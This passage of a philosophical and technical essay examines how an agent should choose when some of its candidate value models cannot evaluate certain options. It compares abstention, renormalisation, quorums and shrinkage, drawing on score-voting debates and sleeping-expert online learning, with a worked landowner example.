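### When a single gap is enough

Each policy in that example is missing from one theory, so it might seem that pairwise abstention is safe when only one option has gaps. With weighted differences, it is not. The thin grove is the landowner's only option with a missing value, and it produces a cycle:

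Meadow over orchard: 0.05, as before

Orchard over thin grove: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05

Thin grove over meadow: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05

She cannot even choose the option with the narrowest defeat, since all three margins are the same.

Suppose that only one option, N, is missing valuations. The other options all have complete totals, which put them in a single order, so any cycle must include N. Only the models that can value N take part in comparisons with it. In a cycle, N beats some option *x* and loses to some option *y*, so N lies above *x* and below *y* on those models' average. The cycle also requires *x* to beat *y* when all the models take part, so leaving out the silent models must reverse the order of *x* and *y*.

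The meadow and the orchard reverse order in this way. The original grove causes no cycle because its average of 0.78 is above both of theirs, but the thin grove does because its average of 0.54 lies between their averages of 0.44 and 0.64. MacAskill's populations have the same structure. Only the larger population has a missing valuation, and the egalitarian theory ranks it between the other two, while the person-affecting view reverses the order of those two.

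Cycles are therefore impossible if the models that can value N rank it either above all the other options or below all of them. They are also impossible if every silent model is silent about every option, as nihilism is, because each comparison then uses the same remaining models, and their totals put all the options in one order.

Replacing weighted differences with Dominance over Theories also removes the cycle if N is the only option that some models cannot value. Suppose that N dominates *x* and *y* dominates N. Then every model that can value N ranks *y* at least as high as *x*, and at least one ranks it higher, so *x* cannot dominate *y*. A longer chain of fully valued options cannot create a cycle either, because dominance among such options is transitive.

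The guarantee does not hold when two options have missing values. Suppose one theory ranks W above X and X above Y but has no value for Z, while another ranks Y above Z and Z above W but has no value for X. Then W dominates X, X dominates Y, Y dominates Z, and Z dominates W.

### Narrower dominance principles

MacAskill thinks Dominance over Theories seems attractive only because it is easy to confuse with a stricter principle, Genuine Dominance over Theories. Under that principle, an agent should choose one option over another if some theories rank it higher and all the others rank the two as equally good. The principle does not apply if any theory has no ranking of the pair, because having no ranking is different from ranking them equally.

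He supports the distinction by comparing two lives. Abraham's wellbeing in successive periods is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bethenel is born one period later, and his wellbeing is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In each of the three periods when both are alive, Abraham is better off by one. Under a principle that ignored the periods when only one of them exists, Abraham would therefore count as better off overall, although Bethenel's wellbeing has a higher total, average and peak, and his life ends better.

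Genuine dominance avoids the cycles, but it no longer supports ignoring nihilism, because nihilists deny that any two options are equally good. Tarsney proposes a repair using John Broome's definition of equality. Two options are equal in this sense if neither is better than the other, everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. If nothing is better than anything else, any two options trivially meet these conditions. All options therefore count as equal under nihilism, and the agent can ignore it. In the policy example, T1 ranks A above B but does not rank C above B, so A and C are not equal on T1, and the cycle does not arise.

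M1 fails the test for the same reason. It ranks the meadow, but not the grove, above the orchard, so the meadow and the grove are not equal on M1. Under Tarsney's repair, the landowner can therefore ignore a model that is silent about everything, but not M1 when she compares the grove with the meadow.

Tarsney worries more about a different problem. Some nihilists hold that no claim about what anyone should do is true, and a dominance principle is such a claim. An agent with 0.99 credence in this kind of nihilism can have at most 0.01 credence in the principle that she should ignore it. Tarsney suggests that the solution, if there is one, is that some norms of rational choice apply to agents whether or not they believe them. Otherwise an agent who is uncertain about a norm needs a higher norm to deal with that uncertainty, then another above it, and so on without end. M1 does not have this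 problem, since a view about the value of plants does not contradict any rule for making decisions.

Ross suggested another modification in correspondence with MacAskill. In this version, an agent should intend an action if some of her theories imply that she has most reason to do it and none implies that she has any reason not to. She can then ignore nihilism, but she can't ignore a theory that implies a reason against every option, like the one about the lawyer and the clarinettist.

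MacAskill replies that the three populations still pose a problem if the agent chooses between them two at a time. The person-affecting view gives no reason against choosing either the equal population or the larger one, because neither choice makes anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The same is true of the larger and prosperous populations. The modified principle therefore gives the same two verdicts as before, which still conflict with the strong case for choosing the prosperous population over the equal one.

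### Are cycles across menus acceptable?

According to MacAskill, Ross responded by modifying the principle and accepting any cycles that remained. The modified principle concerns which of all the available options an agent has most reason to choose, so its cycles arise only across different sets of options. An agent may choose A when the alternative is B, B when the alternative is C, and C when the alternative is A, but she has an answer in each case.

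Whole-decision abstention has this property too. With two options, it is identical to pairwise abstention, so the landowner chooses the meadow over the orchard, the orchard over the thin grove, and the thin grove over the meadow. With all three available, whole-decision abstention leads her to plant the orchard, whereas pairwise abstention selects nothing unless she adds a rule for breaking cycles.

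Cycles across menus can still lose someone money. Suppose the landowner has plans for an orchard and will pay a small fee to exchange them for any option she prefers. An adviser offers her the meadow, then the thin grove, then the orchard. She accepts each offer and ends up with her original plans, having paid three fees. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and MacAskill says that anyone who accepts cycles must explain how to avoid it. He adds that this burden is worth accepting only if there is a good reason for the principle that produces the cycles, and he thinks there is none for Dominance over Theories.

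But he does not reject all such cycles. He calls an account of incomparability "permissive" if it allows this pattern of choices and "hard-line" if it counts the pattern as irrational when only the menu has changed. His own solution to infectious incomparability is permissive, and he suspects that no hard-line account can include it. Ross returns to the subject with Horton in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, which proposes a view meant to cover agents who have credence in indeterminate theories. On this view, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences.

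Whether the cycles are tolerable probably depends on why the valuation is missing. When the landowner leaves M1 out of the comparison between the thin grove and the meadow, the result is the same as if M1 assigned both 0.7. When she leaves it out of the comparison with the orchard, the result is the same as if M1 assigned the thin grove 0.4, like the orchard, and using both values produces the cycle. If the gap reflects real incomparability, there may be no single correct number for these comparisons to contradict. But M1 is unfinished, and anyone who finished it would have to choose one number. No number would preserve both results, because the thin grove beats the meadow only if M1 assigns it more than 0.6 and loses to the orchard only if M1 assigns it less than 0.5.

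## Renormalising over the models that can evaluate

Pairwise abstention led the landowner into a cycle because she in effect gave the thin grove a different value in each comparison. She can avoid this by giving every option a single score, averaged over the models that can value it. This is renormalisation. It divides an option's weighted value by its coverage, which is the total credence of the models that can value the option:

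R(*a*) = (sum of *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*a*) over the models that can value *a*) / (sum of *p*ᵢ over the same models)

Every model can value the meadow and the orchard, so their coverage is 1 and they keep their scores of 0.57 and 0.52. M2 and M3 contribute 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39 to the original grove, and its coverage is 0.5:

N: 0.39 / 0.5 = 0.78

The grove wins with the same score as under whole-decision abstention, but the meadow now stays ahead of the orchard. Each option's score depends only on its own valuations, so cycles are impossible and adding an option cannot change the order of the others.

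The thin grove scores 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.54, between the meadow and the orchard. If it is the only grove available, the landowner keeps the meadow, even though M2 and M3 both rank the thin grove above the meadow and M1 does not rank the two. The meadow wins because M1's value of 0.7 raises its average, while the thin grove has no valuation from M1. Renormalisation therefore violates Dominance over Theories. MacAskill rejects that principle anyway, but the result suggests that M1 is affecting the grove's score even though the formula leaves M1 out.

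### The value that the rule supplies for M1

Leaving M1 out has the same effect as writing a particular number in its empty cell. Suppose the landowner writes *x* there and chooses *x* so that it equals the total she ends up with:

*x* = 0.39 + 0.5*x*, so 0.5*x* = 0.39 and *x* = 0.78

The same holds for any option. If *S* is its weighted value and *C* its coverage, then *S* + (1 − *C*)*x* equals *x* exactly when *x* = *S*/*C*. Renormalising therefore gives the same result as filling in each missing valuation with the weighted average of the available ones.

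In the landowner's case, this gives the grove a value of 0.78 under M1, although M1's highest value for any option is 0.7, for the meadow. She may have chosen the rule to avoid guessing how M1 would count aspens, but she has in effect guessed that M1 would rank the grove above everything else on her list, and nothing in M1 supports that.

Statisticians know this identity well. The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, and its developers average the indicators available for each economy instead of estimating the missing ones. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) calls this a form of "shadow" imputation and warns that the available indicators may dominate and push an economy's rank up or down. Psychologists do the same with incomplete questionnaires. *The Effect of Missing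 Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy* (Perley-Robertson, Pham and Hilton, 2025) points out that the method assumes a person would score similarly on all the items, and that it changes the scale's makeup from one person to the next. The landowner's scores have this defect too, because the meadow's score reflects plants, biomass and birds, while the grove's reflects only biomass and birds.

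### The case for leaving blanks out

The fullest defence of this kind of averaging comes from score voting, in which each voter gives each candidate a number and the candidate with the highest average wins. Voters often know nothing about some candidates. Warren Smith's campaign for score voting argues in *Blanks (Xs)* that they should be able to mark "no opinion", and that the count should average only the numerical scores. A candidate with scores of 9, 15 and 72 and two blanks would get 32.

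One argument for leaving blanks out of the average is that a voter who doesn't score a candidate then has no effect on that candidate's average, which is what the voter wants. Counting the blank as zero would instead treat ignorance as strong opposition.

Another argument is an analogy between voters and dice. Suppose someone rolls 5,000 dice, which may be biased, and 4,000 disappear under the couch. It is sensible to estimate the total by extrapolating from the 1,000 still in view, and absurd to assume that the hidden dice all show zero. *Blanks (Xs)* also openly accepts that this method imputes an opinion, since a voter who leaves a blank adopts the average opinion of the people who know the candidate until there is reason to think otherwise.

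The estimate is good if the number a die shows is unrelated to whether it rolls under the couch. It also helps that the dice all carry the same numbers. If some had faces numbered from 101 to 106, the estimate would depend heavily on which dice stayed in view.

### Comparable levels as well as units

Candidate models can differ in this way. When every model values every option, expected choiceworthiness needs only comparable units, meaning that a difference of 0.1 is equally important on each model. The position of each model's zero does not matter, because adding a constant to all of one model's values changes every option's total by the same amount. Renormalisation also needs comparable levels, so the position of zero matters.

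Suppose the landowner decides to record biomass as the difference from a mature wood, which M2 values at 0.8. This subtracts 0.8 from each of M2's values, so the meadow gets −0.4, the orchard −0.2 and the grove 0.1. M2's preferences are the same as before, and so are the differences between its values. But the scores become

A: 0.35 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.33

B: 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.28

N: (0.03 + 0.12) / 0.5 = 0.30

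and the meadow beats the grove. The meadow and the orchard each lose 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The grove loses twice as much, because M2 has a weight of 0.6 in its average. The weighted differences in pairwise abstention do not have this problem, since the constant cancels when the landowner subtracts one of M2's values from another.

Many value theories do not fix a zero. In standard expected utility theory, for example, an agent's preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) start from this assumption in *Robust Sparse Voting*, which studies votes where each person scores only a few of the options. They prove that, under reasonable conditions, methods that rescale each voter's scores separately, such as by setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, can fail to recover preferences that all the voters share.

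Suppose one model values options P, Q, R and S at 0, 1, 2 and 10. A second, equally probable model gives P and Q the same values but cannot value R or S. After each model's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first model gives Q 0.1 and R 0.2, but the second gives Q 1 because Q is the best option it can value. Q then averages 0.55, while R scores 0.2 from the first model alone. Q therefore ranks above R, although R is better and the models agree on every option they can both value.

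Allouah and colleagues propose an algorithm, Mehestan, that puts two voters' scores on a common scale using the options both have scored. It compares the gaps between those scores to estimate how the voters' units are related, then compares the scores themselves to align the levels. In the example, the gap between P and Q is 1 on the first model and 0.1 on the second, so the algorithm estimates that the first model's scale is stretched relative to the second's. In their simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, Mehestan usually recovered the true scores better than separate rescaling did, but it did worse when the scores were very sparse and few pairs of voters had enough options in common.

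The guarantee assumes that the voters share the same underlying scores and differ only in how they express them. M1 and M2 disagree even about the meadow and the orchard, so they have no shared scores to recover. The landowner could still fix the levels by convention, for instance by measuring each model's values from its own value for the meadow. M2 and M3 both put the thin grove 0.1 above the meadow, so the thin grove scores 0.1, the meadow 0 and the orchard −0.05, and she plants the thin grove. If she measures from the orchard instead, the meadow scores 0.05, the orchard 0 and the thin grove −0.1, and she keeps the meadow. These comparisons formed the cycle under pairwise abstention. The choice of zero point decides where the cycle breaks, and nothing in the three models seems to favour one choice over the other.

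### Options that almost no model can value

Even with levels that everyone accepts, renormalisation can give an improbable model complete control. Suppose a neighbour persuades the landowner to put 0.01 credence in M4, a geomantic theory on which the value of land lies in the flow of its "earth energy". He proposes that she realign the energy of the field (E), which M4 values at 0.95. Her other models contain no such energy, so they cannot tell what the field would be like and have no valuation for E. The other credences shrink so little that their effect on the totals is negligible. E's score is

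E: (0.01 × 0.95) / 0.01 = 0.95

and it beats the grove, the meadow and the orchard. The low credence in M4 should have limited its influence, but it appears both above and below the line and cancels out. M4 would win just as easily with a credence of one in a million.

Score voting has the same problem with unknown candidates. *Why the "quorum rule"*, another page from Smith's campaign, describes a hypothetical candidate whom 99.9% of voters have never heard of and leave blank. The remaining 0.1% belong to his secret cabal and give him the maximum score of 99, so he wins with a perfect average. If voters can write in names that are not on the ballot, plain averaging would always elect an unknown person with one enthusiastic supporter.

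Smith does not think this would happen to candidates on the ballot, because many voters give zero to people they have never heard of, to be safe. In an exit-poll study with seven candidates, voters gave an average of nearly three zeros per ballot, and zeros outnumbered blanks by more than 70%. If 5% of voters give a candidate the maximum 99, half of the rest give him zero, and the others leave him blank, his average is only 9.4, according to *Blanks (Xs)*.

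This defence fails for models that cannot evaluate an option. A cautious voter can write a zero beside an unfamiliar name, but M1 cannot give a precautionary zero to an option it cannot describe. M1 is like a voter who has never heard of a write-in candidate, and Smith agrees that averaging needs protection in that case. *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system* (Shentrup, 2015) opened an online debate on how to treat blanks, in which Smith conceded that such voters cannot give the candidate a precautionary zero. He said he would want a quorum for write-ins, and would prefer elections in which either every candidate or no candidate was a write-in.

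### When silence carries information

The dice argument also assumed that the hidden dice were like the visible ones. For a single option, the error from ignoring a gap has a simple form. It is the difference between the renormalised score and the total the option would have if every model could value it:

error = (1 − coverage) × (average of the evaluating models − average the silent models would have given)

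If the landowner finished M1 and it gave the grove 0.05, the grove's total would be 0.39 + 0.025 = 0.415, and the score of 0.78 would be too high by 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365. The error is zero only if the missing values would, on average, equal those from the other models. Over many options, the errors cancel if values are missing for reasons unrelated to their size, but any single score may still be far off.

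Following Donald Rubin, statisticians distinguish three ways data can be missing. Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any of the values. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on observed values. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the observed values.

Ignoring the gaps is safe on average when values are missing completely at random, but not when they are only "missing at random", meaning that the gaps can be predicted from the values we do have. Suppose M1 mainly lacks values for woody plants that spread underground. M2 gives these plants high values because they have a lot of biomass, while M1 would have given them low values because they form few separate plants. The landowner can see from M2's values where M1's are likely to be missing, but the average of M2 and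 M3 is still too favourable. To correct it, she would have to use how M1's values typically relate to M2's for the same options.

Researchers have often skipped this step. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* cites a survey of articles in 11 education and psychology journals, in which 97% of the studies with evident gaps dropped incomplete cases, either altogether or from the analyses they affected. It calls both practices notorious for producing biased or inefficient estimates in most situations. Dropping incomplete material can also destroy the information needed to correct for the gaps. According to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*, if an analyst discards a whole scale because one item is missing, the discarded items may be the ones that explained the gap, and data missing at random then become data missing not at random. Whole-decision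 abstention similarly discards M1's values for the meadow and the orchard, which are the landowner's only evidence of how M1 compares with M2.

Some evidence also favours averaging whatever is available. *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence* compared six methods in a simulation with that questionnaire, and averaging the available items did best overall. It underestimated the average score by at most 0.3% when 9% of the data were missing and by at most 6% when 35% were missing. Perley-Robertson and colleagues deleted up to half the items from risk assessments of 267 men charged with violence against a partner. Averaging the remaining items predicted who would reoffend about as well as more advanced methods did.

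But Perley-Robertson and colleagues chose the deleted items at random, which is the favourable case. The items on such questionnaires also measure aspects of one thing, so a person's answers are a reasonable guide to the ones they leave out. Rival models, by contrast, are on the agent's list because they disagree. In the research on "sleeping experts" in online learning, forecasts can be compared with what happens, but an agent will probably never learn what value a model would have given to an option it could not evaluate.

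In the debate on blanks, Andy Jennings raised a version of this worry, that a candidate's scores may come mainly from voters with one political outlook. Smith accepted that people who know a candidate may be more favourable than people in general. The connection between being able to evaluate something and favouring it is probably closer for options, because people tend to propose options that look good on some model they find plausible, and that model always has a valuation for the option. The neighbour's proposal for the field is an extreme case, since the only model that can value it is the one it was designed to score well on.

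Searching over many options makes the problem worse, even if valuations are missing completely at random. Suppose two equally probable models have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent considers 100 options that both can value and 100 that only one can value. An average of two independent numbers is extreme less often than a single number, so about 2 of the fully valued options will score above 0.9, compared with about 10 of the half-valued ones. The best half-valued option will score about 0.99 and will probably win. If the other model could value it, that model would give it 0.5 on average, so its expected score under both models is only about 0.75. The best fully valued option scores about 0.94 and is worth that much, but the agent passes it over for an option that scored higher mainly because one model could not value it.

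### Requiring a quorum

One response is to exclude options with too little coverage. The Global Innovation Index includes an economy only if at least 66% of the data are available in each of its two main parts. Before this rule took effect in 2016, more than 40 economies had ranks with 90% confidence intervals covering more than 20 places. In 2025 seven did, and Lagüera González and colleagues credit the stricter rule. Many medical questionnaires use a "Half Rule". In the version that *Missing data considerations for patient reported outcome measures in randomized controlled trials* tested, the analyst averages the remaining answers if fewer than half are missing.

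All of these quorums would exclude the neighbour's proposal, but they would also exclude the aspen grove, whose coverage is exactly 0.5. A quorum of 25% would admit the grove, which would then win. So the landowner's choice depends on which conventional threshold she adopts.

Smith's campaign has changed its threshold several times, as *Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?* explains. At first, a candidate needed numerical scores from half of the voters. But if three hostile factions have 26%, 26% and 48% support, the two small ones can disqualify the strongest candidate by agreeing to leave the third faction's candidate blank. The campaign lowered the threshold to 25% to make such plots harder. Abd ul-Rahman Lomax then pointed out that 26% of voters could secretly write in a candidate, give that candidate the maximum score and win. Under the current rule, a candidate's sum of scores must be at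 least half the largest sum. For the landowner, the largest sum is the meadow's 0.57, so an option needs 0.285. The grove qualifies with 0.39, but the energy proposal, with 0.0095, does not. However, the sums depend on where each model puts its zero. Subtracting 0.8 from M2's values lowers the grove's sum to 0.15, which is less than half of the meadow's new sum of 0.33, so the grove no longer qualifies.

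Jennings objects that under a quorum, a voter who gives one candidate the maximum score and another the minimum can lift the second over the threshold and make it win instead. Credence can have the same effect. Suppose the landowner requires coverage above 0.5, which rules out the grove, and is about to keep the meadow. She then gives 0.05 credence to a new model that values the meadow at 1 and the grove at 0, and reduces her other credences in proportion. The meadow's score rises to 0.59. But because the new model can evaluate the grove, the grove's coverage rises to 0.525, so it now qualifies and wins with a score of 0.71.

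### Shrinking the score towards a default

A softer rule pulls an option's score towards a default value *m*, and pulls harder when coverage is low:

score = (weighted value + *k* × *m*) / (coverage + *k*)

The effect is the same as adding an imaginary model with weight *k* that values every option at *m*. An option whose coverage equals *k* ends up halfway between *m* and its renormalised score. In the debate that Shentrup opened, this appears as the "soft quorum", usually with a default of zero, and Jennings notes that it is equivalent to Laplace smoothing in statistics. With *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, the landowner gets

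A: (0.57 + 0.10) / 1.2 = 0.558

N: (0.39 + 0.10) / 0.7 = 0.70

E: (0.0095 + 0.10) / 0.21 = 0.521

The grove wins, and M4 can no longer take over the decision.

Two other proposals discount options with low coverage without using an explicit default. Eric Sanders would count each blank as the candidate's average multiplied by the share of voters who gave a score, so M1 would value the grove at 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39. Electowiki's *Score voting* describes a "Simple Majority Minimum Denominator", which calculates the average as if at least a majority of voters had given a score. The table counts a coverage of 0.5 as a majority.

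| Rule | A: meadow | B: orchard | N: aspen grove | E: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain renormalisation | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.950 |
| Minimum denominator | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.019 |
| Sanders's rule | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.019 |
| Shrinkage, *k* = 0.2, *m* = 0 | 0.475 | 0.433 | 0.557 | 0.045 |
| Shrinkage, *k* = 0.2, *m* = 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.700 | 0.521 |

The grove wins under every rule except plain renormalisation, though only narrowly under Sanders's. With a default of 0.5, the energy proposal still ranks above the orchard, but its score reflects almost no information about energy. The score is close to 0.5 because that is the default, and the orchard scores not much above 0.5.

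Jennings likes the soft quorum but is bothered that nobody can say how large *k* should be, since it can change the winner. With a default of 0, the grove beats the meadow only if *k* is below about 0.58. Smith replies that any rule meant to guard against small groups of fanatics needs some such number, because the right amount of protection depends on how large a secret group can realistically be. For an agent with several models, *k* should probably depend on how far the models usually agree. If they nearly always agree, the available valuations are a good guide to the missing one, and *k* can be close to 0, which gives nearly plain renormalisation. If the models are unrelated, as in the search over 200 options, the available valuations are no guide to the missing one, and *k* should be very large. The ranking then approaches the one the agent would get by writing *m* in every empty cell.

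Shrinkage does not remove the dependence on levels. With *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, subtracting 0.8 from M2's values gives the meadow 0.358 and the grove 0.357, so the meadow wins again. Lowering *m* to allow for the change in M2's scale widens the meadow's lead.

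## What is proved about renormalising when predictions can be checked

Renormalisation is better justified when the models make forecasts instead of valuations, because the agent later finds out what happened. The proofs come from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a prediction, sees the outcome and adjusts before predicting again.

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied forecasters that make no prediction in some rounds. The field calls any forecaster an "expert", even a very simple program. An expert is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep otherwise, and the learner combines the predictions of the awake experts. One of their examples is sorting news articles by topic. Each word can have its own expert, which makes a prediction only if that word appears in the article. There may be about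 100,000 experts, but most are asleep for any given article.

### One round with a sleeping model

Suppose that M1, M2 and M3 are now three models of how plants spread, with the same credences as before. The question is whether the aspens next door will send up a trunk in the landowner's field this year. M1 describes only plants that grow from seed, so it has no forecast and is asleep. M2 gives the event a probability of 0.8 and M3 gives it 0.3. The learner renormalises over these two:

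(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6

A trunk appears. The learner multiplies each awake model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the event and divides by the mixture's 0.6:

M2: 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.4

M3: 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.1

M1 keeps its weight of 0.5. The weights of M2 and M3 still sum to 0.5, but the odds between them have moved from 3:2 to 4:1, as Bayes' rule requires for two models with these forecasts. If no trunk had appeared, M2 would have fallen to 0.15 and M3 would have risen to 0.35.

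A trick in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2018), work that first appeared in 2009, explains why M1's weight should stay the same. As Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, describe it, the learner acts as if every sleeping expert had made the same forecast as the mixture. This sounds circular, because the mixture then includes M1's forecast. But exactly one number satisfies both conditions, by the same identity that gave the grove its value of 0.78:

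0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6

With this forecast filled in, all three models are awake. Ordinary Bayesian updating then multiplies M1's weight by 0.6/0.6, which leaves it at 0.5. The learner can therefore use an algorithm designed for experts that never sleep.

### The guarantee and its proof

The simplest guarantee is for logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. When the trunk appears, the loss is 0.22 for M2, 1.20 for M3 and 0.51 for the mixture.

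Over the rounds when any given expert is awake, the learner's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the expert's starting weight. This limit is 0.69 for M1, 1.20 for M2 and 1.61 for M3, and it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For M1, this means the mixture gives the outcomes of its waking rounds, taken together, at least half the probability that M1 gives them.

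The proof for a single expert uses the limit on its weight. In each round when the expert is awake, its weight is multiplied by the ratio of its probability for the outcome to the mixture's. The weight starts at *w* and can't exceed 1, because all the weights sum to 1, so the product of these ratios is at most 1/*w*. The logarithm of each ratio is the learner's loss minus the expert's loss in that round, so these differences add up to at most ln(1/*w*). In the example, M2's weight grew by a factor of 4/3, so the learner lost ln(4/3), or 0.29, more than M2 did. The learner can fall behind M2 by at most another 0.92, because M2's weight would then have reached 1.

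Freund and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the learner competes with any fixed mixture of the experts, because there may be no expert that is always awake. Their bound holds even if an adversary chooses which experts sleep, what the others predict and what the outcomes are, so it needs no assumption about why forecasts are missing. This is an advantage over the statistical arguments for renormalising, which fail if values are missing not at random.

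However, the bound covers only the rounds when the expert is awake. If M1 is asleep for a year in which M2 and M3 are both badly wrong, the learner will be badly wrong too, and the guarantee relative to M1 will still hold.

If forecasts are scored by squared error instead, a sleeping expert's share of the weight can rise. If the landowner's learner used a standard rule for squared error (exponential weights with a learning rate of ½), M1's share would rise from 0.5 to about 0.506 in the example, although it made no forecast. The learner assigns M1 the mixture's loss, 0.4² = 0.16, which is lower than the weighted average of M2's and M3's losses, 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.22. Squaring penalises large errors so heavily that an averaged forecast never loses more than the forecasts in it lose on average. The bound for squared error is still a constant. The guarantees are weaker for losses that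 are only known to lie between 0 and 1. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) gives an algorithm whose bound can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, though the excess per round still shrinks towards zero.

A model can also abstain partially. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2021) gives each forecast a confidence level between 0 and 1. With confidence 0.5, the learner treats an expert as making its own forecast with probability one half and the mixture's forecast otherwise. If M1 had given the trunk a probability of 0.9 with that confidence, its weight in the average would have been 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the mixture's forecast would have been 0.7. V'yugin and Trunov use the method to predict electricity consumption with experts tuned to different seasons, whose confidence declines gradually after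 their season ends. Their bound has the same form as before, except that it multiplies the learner's excess loss in each round by the expert's confidence.

### A test on temperature forecasts

The theorem limits how badly the learner can do, but it doesn't show that letting experts sleep improves forecasts. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, tested whether it does with 11 forecasts for 33 French weather stations, up to 84 hours ahead. Six came from three weather models, each in a raw and a statistically corrected version. The other five were quantiles of a set of simulations, from the 10% quantile (the coldest) to the 90% quantile (the warmest).

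The two coldest and two warmest quantiles are poor forecasts on average, so an ordinary mixture soon reduces their weights almost to zero. They are useful mainly when the other forecasts all miss a cold spell or a heatwave. Pfitzner and colleagues therefore trained a second program to predict the error of a mixture without these four. If it predicted that the mixture would be at least 0.5 °C too warm, it activated the two cold quantiles, and if at least 0.5 °C too cold, the two warm ones. They chose the threshold using separate data.

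Over about three and a half years of test data, the root mean squared error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, fell from 1.24 °C with every expert always awake to 1.21 °C with the sleeping experts. The threshold that only 5% of errors exceeded fell from 2.53 °C to 2.46 °C. The improvement in root mean squared error was statistically significant for 36.4% of the combinations of station and forecast length, and the ordinary mixture was significantly better for none. The gain was larger in Chamonix, a mountain town where temperatures are hard to predict. The error of 48-hour forecasts there fell from 1.68 °C to 1.54 °C.

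These are modest gains over a method that was already good, and they depend on the second program, which decided when the quantiles should abstain. With perfect predictions of when to use them, the overall error would have been 1.08 °C. The study used squared error and a different way of updating weights, so it doesn't test the theorem for logarithmic loss. But it does show why protecting a specialist's weight while it abstains can help. In December 2021, every forecast for Chamonix except the two cold quantiles was much too warm, and the ordinary mixture could not restore the quantiles' weights in time.

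### Should a model that is often silent keep its credence?

An agent with several world models has the same problem as the learner when one of its models cannot describe an observation. Bayes' rule needs a probability for the observation from every model, and the result depends on what the agent substitutes for the missing one. If the landowner substitutes 0 for M1's missing probability of the new trunk, M1 is eliminated. If she substitutes 1, her credence in M1 rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and if she substitutes 0.5, as for a coin toss, it falls to about 0.45. Under the Chernov and Vovk trick, her credence in M1 stays at 0.5 and the observation changes only how the rest is divided between M2 and M3.

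This seems a fair default, because M1 made no forecast that could be checked against the trunk, and the learner's guarantee relative to M1 still holds. But the theorem doesn't show that 0.5 is the right credence. Freund and colleagues make no assumptions about probability and say that the weights should be regarded simply as numbers. To read them as probabilities that a model is correct, the landowner has to assume that M1, if someone completed it, would have made the same forecast about the trunk as the mixture did.

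The assumption becomes harder to accept the longer M1 makes no predictions. During that time, M2 and M3 can only exchange the half of the credence that they already have, so M2 could predict every new trunk for twenty years and never rise above 0.5. If the landowner instead scored M1 as if it had given probability 0.5 to each outcome, and M2 kept giving 0.8 to what happened, the odds of M1 against M2 would fall by a factor of more than 100 in ten rounds. That seems too harsh on a model that might be excellent for plants that grow from seed. It would repeat the mistake of the ordinary temperature mixture, which left too little weight on experts that were needed later.

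The right policy probably depends on what M1 is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover only plants that grow from seed, its lack of a prediction about root shoots doesn't count against it, and it should keep its credence. If it is meant to be a complete account of how plants spread, a trunk that rises from a neighbour's roots is evidence against it, and its credence should fall.

A worse problem arises when only one model is awake. Suppose that only M4, the neighbour's theory of earth energy, forecasts the readings of an instrument he has built. M4 gives a probability of 0.99 to a rise, and the reading falls. Since no other model was awake, the mixture also gave 0.99 to a rise, so the update multiplies M4's credence by 0.01/0.01, which leaves it unchanged however many times this happens.

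The landowner can prevent this by adding a crude model that gives probability 0.5 to each answer to every yes-or-no question. If it has the same credence as M4, 0.01, the mixture gives only 0.255 to a fall, and a single failure cuts M4's credence to about 0.0004. The crude model does for forecasts what the imaginary model in the shrinkage rule did for valuations. Because it is always awake, it also guarantees that her total loss over all rounds exceeds the loss from forecasting 0.5 each time by at most ln(100), or about 4.6.

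An agent may also think of a new model only after years of observations. Mourtada and Maillard compare two ways to handle this. One treats the new model as present but inactive from the start. The other, which they call the "muting trick", gives it no weight until it arrives and then a share of the total. For logarithmic loss, the simplest versions of the two give identical forecasts. If all models start equal, a fourth arrives with a weight of one quarter, and each of the other three loses a quarter of its weight. From then on, the learner's excess loss relative to the new model is at most the logarithm of the number of models that have arrived so far. Mourtada and Maillard prefer muting for harder tasks, such as competing with a sequence of models that switches back to older ones, because it needs less computation, which doesn't settle how much an agent should believe a model that has made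 no forecasts for a long time.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to valuations

In every round of these games, the learner sees an outcome that determines everyone's loss. The landowner sees no such outcome after planting the aspen grove. She can weigh it and count the birds, but M1, M2 and M3 are theories of value and disagree about how much such facts matter, so she cannot measure whether the grove was really worth 0.78. Without a loss, she has no basis for updating the models' weights, and there is no total loss for a theorem to bound.

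Revealing the value would still not justify the score she gave the grove. The bound relative to M1 excludes rounds when M1 is asleep, as it is for the grove. The bound also limits a total over many rounds, and she may plant the field only once.

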